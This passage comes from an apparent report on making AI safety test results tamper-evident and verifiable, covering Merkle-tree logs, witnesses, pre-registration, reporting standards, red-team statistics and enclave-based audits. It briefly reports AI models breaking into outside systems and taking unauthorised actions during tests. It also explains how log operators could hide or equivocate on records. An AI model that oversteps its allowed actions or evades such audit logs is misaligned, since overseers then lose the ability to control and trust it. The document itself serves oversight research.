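4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root.

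If they match, transcript 3 was in the tree and nobody has changed it. This is called an *inclusion proof*, and it doesn't require the auditor to see the other seven transcripts. To pass off a false transcript, the developer would have to find hashes that lead from it to the same root, which would mean breaking the hash function.

For n records, the proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the number of records adds only one hash. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes.

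| Records in the tree | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 481 million | 29 | 928 bytes |

The last row uses the approximate number of transcripts in Anthropic's second search for break-ins, so a proof that a particular transcript belonged to that collection would be less than a kilobyte.

Laurie and colleagues put a 0 byte in front of each record before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could join the hashes h1 and h2, pass off the resulting 64 bytes as a record, and produce a valid proof for it.

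### Proving that old entries are still there

An auditor also needs to know that a growing log still contains everything it held at the last check. Suppose the log held four transcripts then, with root h1234, and now holds eight. The developer supplies h5678 as a *consistency proof*, and the auditor hashes the old root together with it. If the result equals the new root, the first four transcripts are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

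The proof is slightly longer if the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the tree. For a log that has grown from six transcripts to eight, the developer supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor uses the first two to rebuild the old root, and all three to rebuild the new one. Under RFC 6962, a consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the longest inclusion proof. For 481 million transcripts, the limit is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. In 2021, the IETF published a second version of the standard, RFC 9162, which includes both kinds of proof.

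The auditor has to store only the last root and can ask for a new proof every day, but tampering is detected only if someone asks. If nobody outside the company keeps an old root, the company can rebuild a Merkle tree as easily as a hash chain.

### Hiding a score while fixing it

Developers will not want to publish every test result on the day of the test. Publishing a hash instead commits them to the result, but a bare hash does not keep a short record secret. If the record is a score from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches.

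A *commitment* prevents this by mixing in a secret random value, r:

commitment = SHA-256(r ‖ score)

If r is 32 bytes long, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try. To reveal the score later, the developer hands over r and the score, and the reader recalculates the hash. The developer can't switch to a better score, because finding another r that gives the same hash with that score is infeasible.

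Every record needs its own secret. In the eight-record tree, the proof for transcript 3 includes h4, so if record 4 were a score hashed without one, the auditor could work out the score from h4 without permission. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) gives the same warning about hashing any field with only a few likely values.

A developer could also cheat by publishing a separate commitment to each of the 101 scores and later opening the most flattering one. Readers can prevent this by insisting on one numbered commitment per test. A developer might also claim to have lost the secret value for an embarrassing result, so that nobody can open the commitment. To guard against this, an outside party could hold a copy of the value, or readers could treat an unopened commitment as a missing result.

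### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest log operator can also keep two logs. Suppose a developer shows its regulator a log that includes a worrying test and shows the public one that leaves it out. Each log has its own root, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs are valid within that log, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. Kao's proof of what Kao calls "non-equivocation" doesn't help here, because it covers two histories with the same final hash, and these two have different ones.

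Readers can catch a cheating operator by comparing roots. The operator signs each root together with the number of entries, so two different signed roots for the same number of entries are proof of cheating that the operator can't deny. Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who used the logs to exchange roots this way, which they called gossip. They left the method to a later document, and the IETF never finished a standard for it.

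A more organised version of the same defence uses *witnesses*, outside parties that each remember the last root they signed. When the operator presents a new root, a witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the new log extends the old one. Readers then refuse any root without enough countersignatures.

Suppose there are three witnesses and readers require two signatures. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, so the operator can get two conflicting histories signed only if at least one witness cheats. In general, if readers require t signatures out of n, with t more than half of n, the operator needs at least 2t − n dishonest witnesses. Requiring four signatures out of five raises this minimum to three.

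Witnesses can do this without seeing any transcripts, so a rival company or a university could serve as one. But a witness also can't tell whether the records are true.

The website certificate system is moving in this direction. In the January version of IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), each certificate authority keeps a log of everything it issues, and outside parties countersign it. The certificate consists of these signatures and an inclusion proof. Browsers currently accept a log operator's promise to add a certificate later, but in the new design a certificate can't exist until it is in the log.

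### What public logs have caught

Certificate Transparency's best-known success came in September 2015, when Google searched the public logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had signed it during an internal test. Symantec searched its records and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google then found several more in the logs within minutes. Symantec searched again and found another 164 certificates for 76 website names, plus 2,458 certificates for names that nobody had registered.

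Anthropic also missed something when it first searched its own records in July 2026, and in both cases the gap came to light once outsiders were involved. In Symantec's case, though, outsiders needed no permission to look. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate from June 2016. In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer used the logs to find another batch of improper certificates. The resulting investigation led Google to question at least 30,000 certificates that Symantec's partners had handled. Symantec strongly disputed that figure, but Chrome gradually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, completing the process in October 2018.

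Evidence can also sit in a public log for a long time before anyone notices it. In September 2025, Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, the earliest in February 2024. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare acknowledged that its monitoring should have caught them. Most browsers did not trust Fina, which limited the danger.

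Log operators have also had failures. Google's Aviator log missed its 24-hour deadline in November 2016. In May 2020, attackers broke into a DigiCert server through a flaw in its management software and may have obtained the signing key for one of its logs, which would have let them sign a false history. In 2021, one wrong bit in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, perhaps caused by a hardware fault, meant its entries no longer produced the root it had signed. Outsiders already held the signed root, so DigiCert couldn't quietly repair the log and had to retire it. Websites kept working because their certificates usually had timestamps from other logs too. AI developers would need the same kind of backup, since an accidental fault in a log can look the same as tampering.

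In *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion on Chrome's policy mailing list, one participant pointed out that RFC 6962 is inconsistent about what a log operator must do by the deadline. The operator might only have to add the certificate to a signed tree, or might also have to publish that tree so that others can see it. A rule for AI test logs should specify whether the deadline covers publication.

### Logs for AI agents

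Several researchers have recently built or proposed similar logs for AI agents. Zhang's PunkGo records agents' actions on a user's computer in a Merkle tree modelled on RFC 6962, and handles about 400 actions a second. Agents can't alter earlier entries, but a person with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. Zhang excludes this case, but it is the main worry for an AI developer's own tests, because the developer has full control of the computers.

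Hashing can't protect a log entry that is lost before it is saved. A program can report that it has recorded an action while the entry is still only in the computer's temporary memory, where a crash would destroy it. The program can instead wait for the storage drive to confirm that it has saved the entry, but this is much slower. On an Apple M4 Pro chip, Beshane's prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting and about 240 when it waited. The typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

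The cryptography added very little time; building and signing a Merkle tree of 100,000 records took less than a tenth of a second. Beshane's figures are more credible than most in this field because Beshane rebuilt the system around claims that others could test, after an earlier version's performance claims could not be reproduced with its released code. Each receipt now records whether the program had confirmed that the entry was saved.

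One such machine would need about 23 days to save an entry for each of 481 million transcripts at the slower speed, or about five hours at the faster speed. A developer could shorten the 23 days by using more machines or saving entries in batches. For a single test, the delay hardly matters because a model often takes several seconds to choose its next action, so it makes sense to save each action before carrying it out. This would probably have preserved some of what was lost from OpenAI's Hugging Face transcripts when virtual machines reset.

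Beshane's prototype still lets whoever holds the signing key drop records before sealing them into a tree, or keep two versions of the log. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a hash chain with regular RFC 3161 timestamps on summaries of the log. It has the same weakness, because an operator can suppress an entry before the next timestamp. More frequent timestamps would shorten that window. Racioppi has published a plan for testing the system but no results. Another draft, hosted by the IETF, adds independent witnesses to the logs of individual agents.

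### The IETF's general standard

The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is turning the idea behind Certificate Transparency into a general standard. Its main document is RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. The group designed the architecture with software in mind, but it works for any signed statement, including a test result.

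An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a *transparency service*. The service checks the signature, applies its published rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. Unlike a Certificate Transparency operator, the service must add the statement before it releases the receipt. An issuer corrects a statement by adding a new one, and the old one stays in the log.

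If a statement is too large or sensitive to share, the issuer can send a hash of it instead. Birkholz and colleagues warn that outsiders may still be able to work out the order in which a company built and signed its products. A burst of entries in an AI developer's log might similarly reveal that a new model was close to release.

RFC 9943 came out in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of formal IETF standard. RFC 9942, the format for receipts, and RFC 9995, a format for signing hashes, followed within weeks. In late November, the standard way for programs to communicate with a transparency service was still with the IETF's editors, according to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. That page also lists 39 related documents, about half of them on AI. One is a proposal to use PRML to register the pass marks for AI tests before the tests run. Nearly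 all 39 are drafts by individuals, which anyone can submit and which the IETF has not endorsed.

Slides from the group's July meeting, published by IETF (2026), show that this work is at an early stage. Seven teams had tried to make their systems work together, and each had needed its own rule for turning a record into the exact bytes to hash. If one system stored a score as 0.5 and another as 0.50, the hashes would not match, and an auditor could mistake the difference for tampering. One speaker proposed that the group standardise this step and leave the meaning of AI records to others. The group's future scope was still under discussion.

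### Rejecting unlogged tests

These logs can prove that someone entered a record and when, but not that they entered every record. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register false statements, or register only the statements they like. Kamimura's *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (2026) proposes a log of requests that an AI system has refused. An August version of the draft, IETF's *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), says the log can't reveal that a system has bypassed it.

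Browsers get around this by rejecting unlogged certificates, so a forger who hides a certificate from the logs can't use it to fool a victim's browser. A developer whose test gives an alarming result, however, has already learned what it wanted to know and never has to show the result to anyone. If readers rejected all unlogged results, developers would have to log the good ones, but they could still hide the bad ones.

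One possible gate is model release. A regulator or large customer could refuse any model that lacks receipts for a list of required tests, much as medical journals refuse unregistered trials. This would reveal whether a developer had skipped a required test or left it out of the log, but not whether it had run a test eight times and logged only the best attempt.

To catch that, the gate would have to come before the run. The servers that hold the model could refuse to start a session until the log had returned a receipt. Racioppi's design does something similar for agents. Every request to an outside tool passes through a logging program, and the tools accept connections from nowhere else. But an AI developer owns the servers and can run a second copy of the model without the gate. Trusted processors, which can sign a statement of what software they ran, might make this harder.

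Auditors could also compare the log with a separate count. IETF's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), an individual draft about access to databases, argues that establishing completeness requires a second record from another party, such as the database's own count of requests. A later version adds that one company often runs both systems and can suppress the count. For AI tests, the second record could be a cloud provider's bill. If the log accounts for 600 hours of computing and the bill shows 1,000, the auditor can ask about the other 400. The bill wouldn't show what the developer had run, and a developer with its own data centres would have no such bill, so someone else would need to meter its computers.

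## Pre-registration and reporting standards for AI evaluations

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever a developer puts into it, so someone still has to decide what belongs in it. *Pre-registration* partly settles this by having the tester deposit a dated plan before the test. A *reporting standard* lists what the tester should disclose afterwards.

### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena is a popular website that ranks AI models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model there, publish the best score and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

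Reporting only the highest score among the 27 versions inflates the result even if no one falsifies a measurement. If the versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score up or down by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The real versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the top version's lead may have been genuine, but a reader who sees only one score can't tell how much.

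Chatbot Arena measures how much people like a model's answers, which has little to do with safety. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest score rather than the highest. The STREAM reporting standard (McCaslin et al.) cites the Arena finding and warns that similar problems could arise in safety testing.

A low score on such a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, for example by giving the model tools, extra attempts and better prompts. Testers call this *elicitation*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each described some of their methods, although OpenAI did not say which tests it had used some of them in. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and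 Alibaba Cloud, the entry is "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done elicitation without reporting it. All eight developers have released newer models since the comparison.

McCaslin and colleagues describe other gaps. Some developers claim that a model scores above the human average without saying which humans. Others modify a published test without explaining how. OpenAI, for instance, turned a multiple-choice biology test into one with open-ended questions for its o3 model. That made the test harder and more realistic, but readers need to know about such changes before comparing the score with others.

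### Fixing the plan before the test

The most detailed proposal for pre-registering AI tests comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. It has six phases:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. Choose the methods, justify them, and specify how to analyse the data.
3. Write a project plan and deposit everything decided so far in a time-stamped repository.
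4. Run a pilot, fix any problems, and collect the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and look into anything unexpected.
6. Draw conclusions, explain every departure from the plan, and deposit the final report alongside it.

For Anthropic's RNA design test, the deposited plan would have included the two thresholds, the scores they applied to, the eight attempts and the two hours of tool use. Anthropic would then have added its later measures as a change to the plan, with a date and an explanation.

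To discourage developers from running a test before registering it, Carro and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the plan and request changes, so that any existing results no longer match the revised plan. This would probably deter a team whose tests take months, but a developer that can repeat a test overnight would lose very little.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a better protection against p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the result you want. Researchers who use language models can p-hack by switching models or settings. The team first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their data, the configurations, the rules for excluding outputs, and the thresholds for counting a result as hacked. They then ran the plan on six models released after that date.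 Nobody outside the companies that developed those models could have tried the plan on them beforehand.

The researchers also registered a rule for which future models would count, to prevent themselves from choosing convenient ones later. The rule included mid-tier conversational models from four named providers and excluded small and special-purpose versions. Only the first eligible model served as the confirmatory test, and the researchers labelled their analyses of later models exploratory.

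An AI developer testing its own model can't get the same protection, because it has the model long before anyone else does. It could deposit the plan before training begins, which would limit what it could have seen when writing the plan. But it wouldn't yet know the model's abilities, so it would have to change some of the tests later.

One of the main practical objections to pre-registration is that models keep changing. Developers test many saved versions during training and may adjust the safeguards in the last week before release. Carro and colleagues recommend specifying in advance which tests will track progress during development and which will apply to the final model. Developers can log other changes as amendments. Each amendment would give the date, the old and new text, the reason, and whether anyone had seen results by then. The last of these matters most, because a threshold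 changed before the first run is much less suspicious than one changed after it.

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of prediction systems, logs 147 amendments, each with evidence that someone checked it, and four launches that the researchers halted because of defects. They also kept every negative result. This is unusually candid, but few readers will work through 147 changes to find the three or four that affect the conclusion. The researchers partly solved this problem by disclosing, next to the relevant results, the amendments that affected a hypothesis.

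There is little evidence so far on how well pre-registration works for AI safety tests. Carro and colleagues provide six worked examples, including one in which red-teamers look for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods. Five of the examples apply the method to studies that already existed, and the sixth is hypothetical, so none shows a team committing to a plan and then following it. Carro and colleagues also report that the UK's AISI uses pre-registration, which AISI said in 2024 speeds up its work while maintaining quality. This is AISI's judgment of its own procedures, and nobody seems to have compared registered and unregistered AI tests as Kaplan and Irvin did for heart trials.

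Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval on very short timelines or for routine tests with settled methods, and doubt that it can cover everything a large developer does. Pre-release testing is often both rushed and routine. However, developers also use safety test results as evidence in audits and high-stakes decisions, where Carro and colleagues consider the method most valuable. A reasonable compromise would be to register a standard plan once for each routine test and record only the differences for each new model.

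### What to disclose afterwards

STREAM covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has six groups of items:

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would indicate or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
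| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to draw out its abilities |
| Model performance | Typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they performed, or why a human comparison would not work |
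| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and notable disagreements |

The last group of disclosures that McCaslin and colleagues want from developers is the most unusual. Developers would report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, because a reader might trust a conclusion reached in two days less than one reached in a month. They would also report disagreements, because an average would have hidden the split among the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1. Finally, they would disclose whether they registered in advance what would disprove their conclusion.

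A developer could satisfy every item and still have run a poor test, because the standard covers only the quality of reporting. It also doesn't cover red-teaming, although many of its items would be useful there.

Some of these disclosures could help someone build a weapon. A published test can also end up in the next model's training data, and that model would then score well by reproducing memorized answers. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave out the sensitive details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

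Pre-registered plans can leak in the same way, and developers can also keep them private. A developer could deposit the plan with a trusted third party, or publish a commitment to it when registering it and hand over the plan later. But a commitment protects nobody if the plan stays sealed, so someone other than the developer should have the right to open it and compare it with the results.

### How much developers report now

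In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how far current reporting falls short. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who run or rely on tests, and built a tool that collects published results and flags missing information. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results.

The tool also shows exactly what a score refers to. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-question version of the test, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Other flags show whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, and whether different sources used comparable set-ups. Anyone can report an error on the tool's website, and the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the tool, keeps versions of its corrections.

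Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how randomly the model chose its words. Where developers and outsiders both reported results, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6%. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score, so readers had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations reported scores, they differed by more than 5% about half the time.

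Most of these benchmarks measure general abilities, and a developer may be more careful with a test for biological weapons. The tool can also miss a detail in a developer's long PDF. Still, if two organisations often get different scores for the same model, an auditor who has only the developer's number should be cautious.

Ghosh and colleagues mostly leave commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. Their tool has a field for pre-registration, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, according to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a page about the small timestamping project for AI tests. The page's author is promoting a pre-registration tool and so has an interest in this finding. The empty fields don't prove that nobody registered a plan, but they suggest that readers rarely see one.

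### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary draft guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the PRML page, the draft explicitly compares writing down criteria in advance with scientific pre-registration. Comments closed on March 31, but as of early December NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

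An international network with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers automated tests but not red-teaming. It leaves problems specific to testing AI agents to other guidance, though many of its practices also apply to agents. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were working as agents, so the document leaves out much of what those incidents involved.

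NIST has since turned to uplift studies, which STREAM and PREP-Eval largely leave to other standards. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on November 24, with comments open until February 22.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) goes further, proposing that each country require developers to register their most capable models in a national registry before deployment. Each entry would include the model's size, training data, computing power, security measures and functions, and the methods and results of any evaluations the developer had run. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. The government would keep sensitive information confidential and would not use the registry to license models.

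McKernon and colleagues want to enforce registration mainly through customers, who could use only registered models. Developers that failed to comply would also be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. The customer rule is probably stronger, because it works more like a browser rejecting an unlogged certificate than like the FDA's unused fines. It would work best against a developer that didn't register. A developer that registered its model but left out a bad test result would still have a valid entry, since only the developer knows which tests it ran.

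### What a clean red-team result proves

Developers often report that red-teamers found no harmful outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a result can establish. Its central calculation, the rule of three, is an old one from medical statistics.

Suppose a model produces a harmful output with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances on another. The probability of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, a tester can set this probability to 5%:

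(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 attempts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. Over a million similar requests, that model would produce about 10,000 harmful outputs.

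The approximation is poor for very small tests, so this table uses the exact formula:

| Clean attempts | Highest plausible failure rate (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

AISI's early red-teamers usually tried each scenario once, and a single clean attempt rules out almost nothing. In AISI's later cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. If AISI had stopped after three runs, it would have had a roughly even chance of seeing no unauthorised actions.

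Kaur does not conclude that safety tests are worthless. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all 520, the odds that it fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it fails 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. To bound a failure rate at one in 100,000, testers would need almost 300,000 attempts without a failure. For catastrophes that rare, they need other kinds of evidence, such as a demonstration that the model lacks the ability to cause them.

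The mathematics behind the 3/n bound is simple, and Kaur doesn't claim it is new. It is harder to justify the assumption that the test resembles real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 questions from real users, and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts match real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks. A developer should therefore describe the bound as applying to its test, and explain separately why real use should be similar.

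### Counting every attempt

The rule of three works only if n, the number of independent attempts, is correct, and a developer can miscount without lying. An expert may send a model 100 messages, adjusting each one after reading the last reply. Kaur counts that as one attempt, because the messages depend on each other. A second attempt would need a different tester or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

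Similar prompts cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a tester writes 30 templates and makes ten variations of each, for 300 prompts. If results from the same template have even a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 prompts give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

Anthropic's disclosure for Claude 2, an older model, shows why evaluation records need to state the unit being counted. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led to an answer rated more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had generated five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore couldn't calculate the rate per answer, which mattered most to users because they receive individual answers.

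Testers should also record when they planned to stop. If a model fails 1% of the time and the tester keeps going until it passes 300 attempts in a row, the tester will eventually succeed, after an average of about 1,940 attempts and 19 failures. A report that mentions only the last 300 attempts makes the model look much safer than it is. Repeating the whole test and reporting only a batch without failures has the same effect. With 20 separate batches of 300 attempts, the chance that at least one batch has no failures is about 63%.

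A stopping rule can also make a model look worse. A red-teamer who stops at the first failure and divides one by the number of attempts will, on average, report a failure rate of about 4.7% for the same model. In all these cases, a reader could correct the estimate with a log of every attempt and the stopping rule, but not with only the final transcripts, even if their hashes were valid.

Kaur wants testers to report how well their method works on a *positive control*, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the tested model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such control models but almost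 never publish the success rates.

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harmful-output rate reported with exact counts of both failures and attempts. Developers already have these counts when they finish a test, so publishing them would take very little work.

### Red-teaming without a complete plan

Kaur recommends registering the types of harm, the failure rates a test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. This suits a fixed set of prompts better than skilled red-teaming, where the most useful idea may come from an unexpected reply during testing. If testers had to list every attack in advance, they would probably miss the failures nobody had thought of.

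Carro and colleagues reply that pre-registration allows exploration and only makes clear which decisions were made in advance, but they advise against using PREP-Eval for purely exploratory work. A red team can still set the model version, the number of testers, the hours available, the severity scale and the stopping rule beforehand. It can also label each session as planned or exploratory before the session starts.

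Labeling a test as pre-registered or exploratory matters much more when the test finds no problem than when it finds one. If a tester gets a model to give dangerous instructions, and others can reproduce the result, the model can clearly do it, whether or not anyone planned the attack. But an exploratory session that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, particularly if nobody counted the attempts.

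Testers can also follow an exploratory discovery with a planned test. After the compiler incident with Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic's outside partner could have registered a second test with a fixed number of runs to measure how often the model did this. The second test should use only new runs. The original runs led testers to notice the problem, so including them would tend to overstate the rate.

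## Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs of test results

A timestamped hash can show that a developer recorded a score on a certain day, but not that any model produced it. An outsider could check the score by repeating the test, but would need the model and the questions, which their owners usually keep secret. There are two ways to check a score without revealing the model or the questions. A special processor can run the test and sign a statement of what it ran, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answers.

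### A secret model and a secret test

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a *mutual privacy problem*, in which developers and evaluators each need something the other wants to hide. Developers protect their models' weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), designs and training methods, while evaluators protect their questions, which could end up in a model's training data or help someone cause harm.

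Evaluators usually reach a company's model through servers that the company runs, so the company can record every question. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI puzzles, not the fully secret one. They find that proposals for outside testing rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

### How a processor vouches for software

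Some processors can set aside a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, which works like a small sealed computer inside a larger one. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's administrator can't read or change it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it. The chip can then sign this hash, called a *measurement*, with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The signed statement is an *attestation*.

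*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for anyone who receives an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the measurement must match software the recipient trusts, and the attestation must include a random number the recipient has just sent. The random number stops someone from replaying an old attestation.

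A matching measurement shows that the expected program started, but that program could still be badly written or send secrets over the network, so someone has to read its code first or pay an auditor to do it.

### A test inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that tests a model this way. An audit goes through these steps:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
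2. The enclave starts from public software, creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes an attestation that includes the public key.
3. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts the model and the test.
5. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the signing.
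6. The test code outputs one overall score. The enclave then hashes the model and the test, and the processor signs an attestation that ties the score to those hashes.
7. The enclave publishes the score and the attestation in a public log, then shuts down.

The published pseudocode for step 6 includes the two hashes in the signed data but, unlike the description, leaves out the score. This is probably a mistake, but an engineer who followed the pseudocode literally would build a system in which someone could attach a false score to a genuine attestation.

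A bigger problem for later auditors is that only the score leaves the enclave. The transcripts disappear when it shuts down, so nobody could search them months later, as Anthropic searched its own after its models broke into outside systems. Limiting the output makes sense, because test code that could export anything might be used to steal the developer's weights. But instead of discarding the transcripts, the enclave could encrypt them for a future auditor and include their hash in the attestation.

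### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They compressed the model by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, then tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; XSum, which tests summarising; and ToxicChat, which they used to measure how often the model gave toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models.

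| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor, but it needed a larger rented machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Most of the remaining difference comes from not using a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor without the enclave.

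Anthropic's RNA design test allowed up to a million tokens per attempt. Generating that many would take the enclave more than six days, but the GPU less than an hour and a half. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection, such as Nvidia's H100, could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. In 2025, though, they noted that this protection did not extend across multiple GPUs, which the largest models need.

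Compression can also make a safety test misleading. The prototype lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. In a test for dangerous abilities, the compressed model could score below the threshold even if the full model would not.

### Proving the calculation

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. For a language model, the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights and later supplies a proof that those weights produce a given reply to a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

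A model computes its reply through a huge number of additions, multiplications and table lookups. The proof system expresses these steps as equations and commits the developer to all the intermediate values. It then checks random combinations of the equations. A developer that changed even one step would almost certainly fail the check, because it can't predict which combinations it will have to satisfy.

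Test results are difficult to prove cryptographically because ordinary AI software rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests it handles at once. A tiny difference can change one word of the model's output, and then every word after it. Proof systems therefore usually replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and exact rounding rules.

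South and colleagues proposed using cryptographic proofs for evaluations in 2024, but Schnabl and colleagues considered them orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that in 2024 a system called zkLLM became the first to produce proofs for replies from a model with 13 billion parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, producing a proof took 388 seconds and checking it took about two seconds, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

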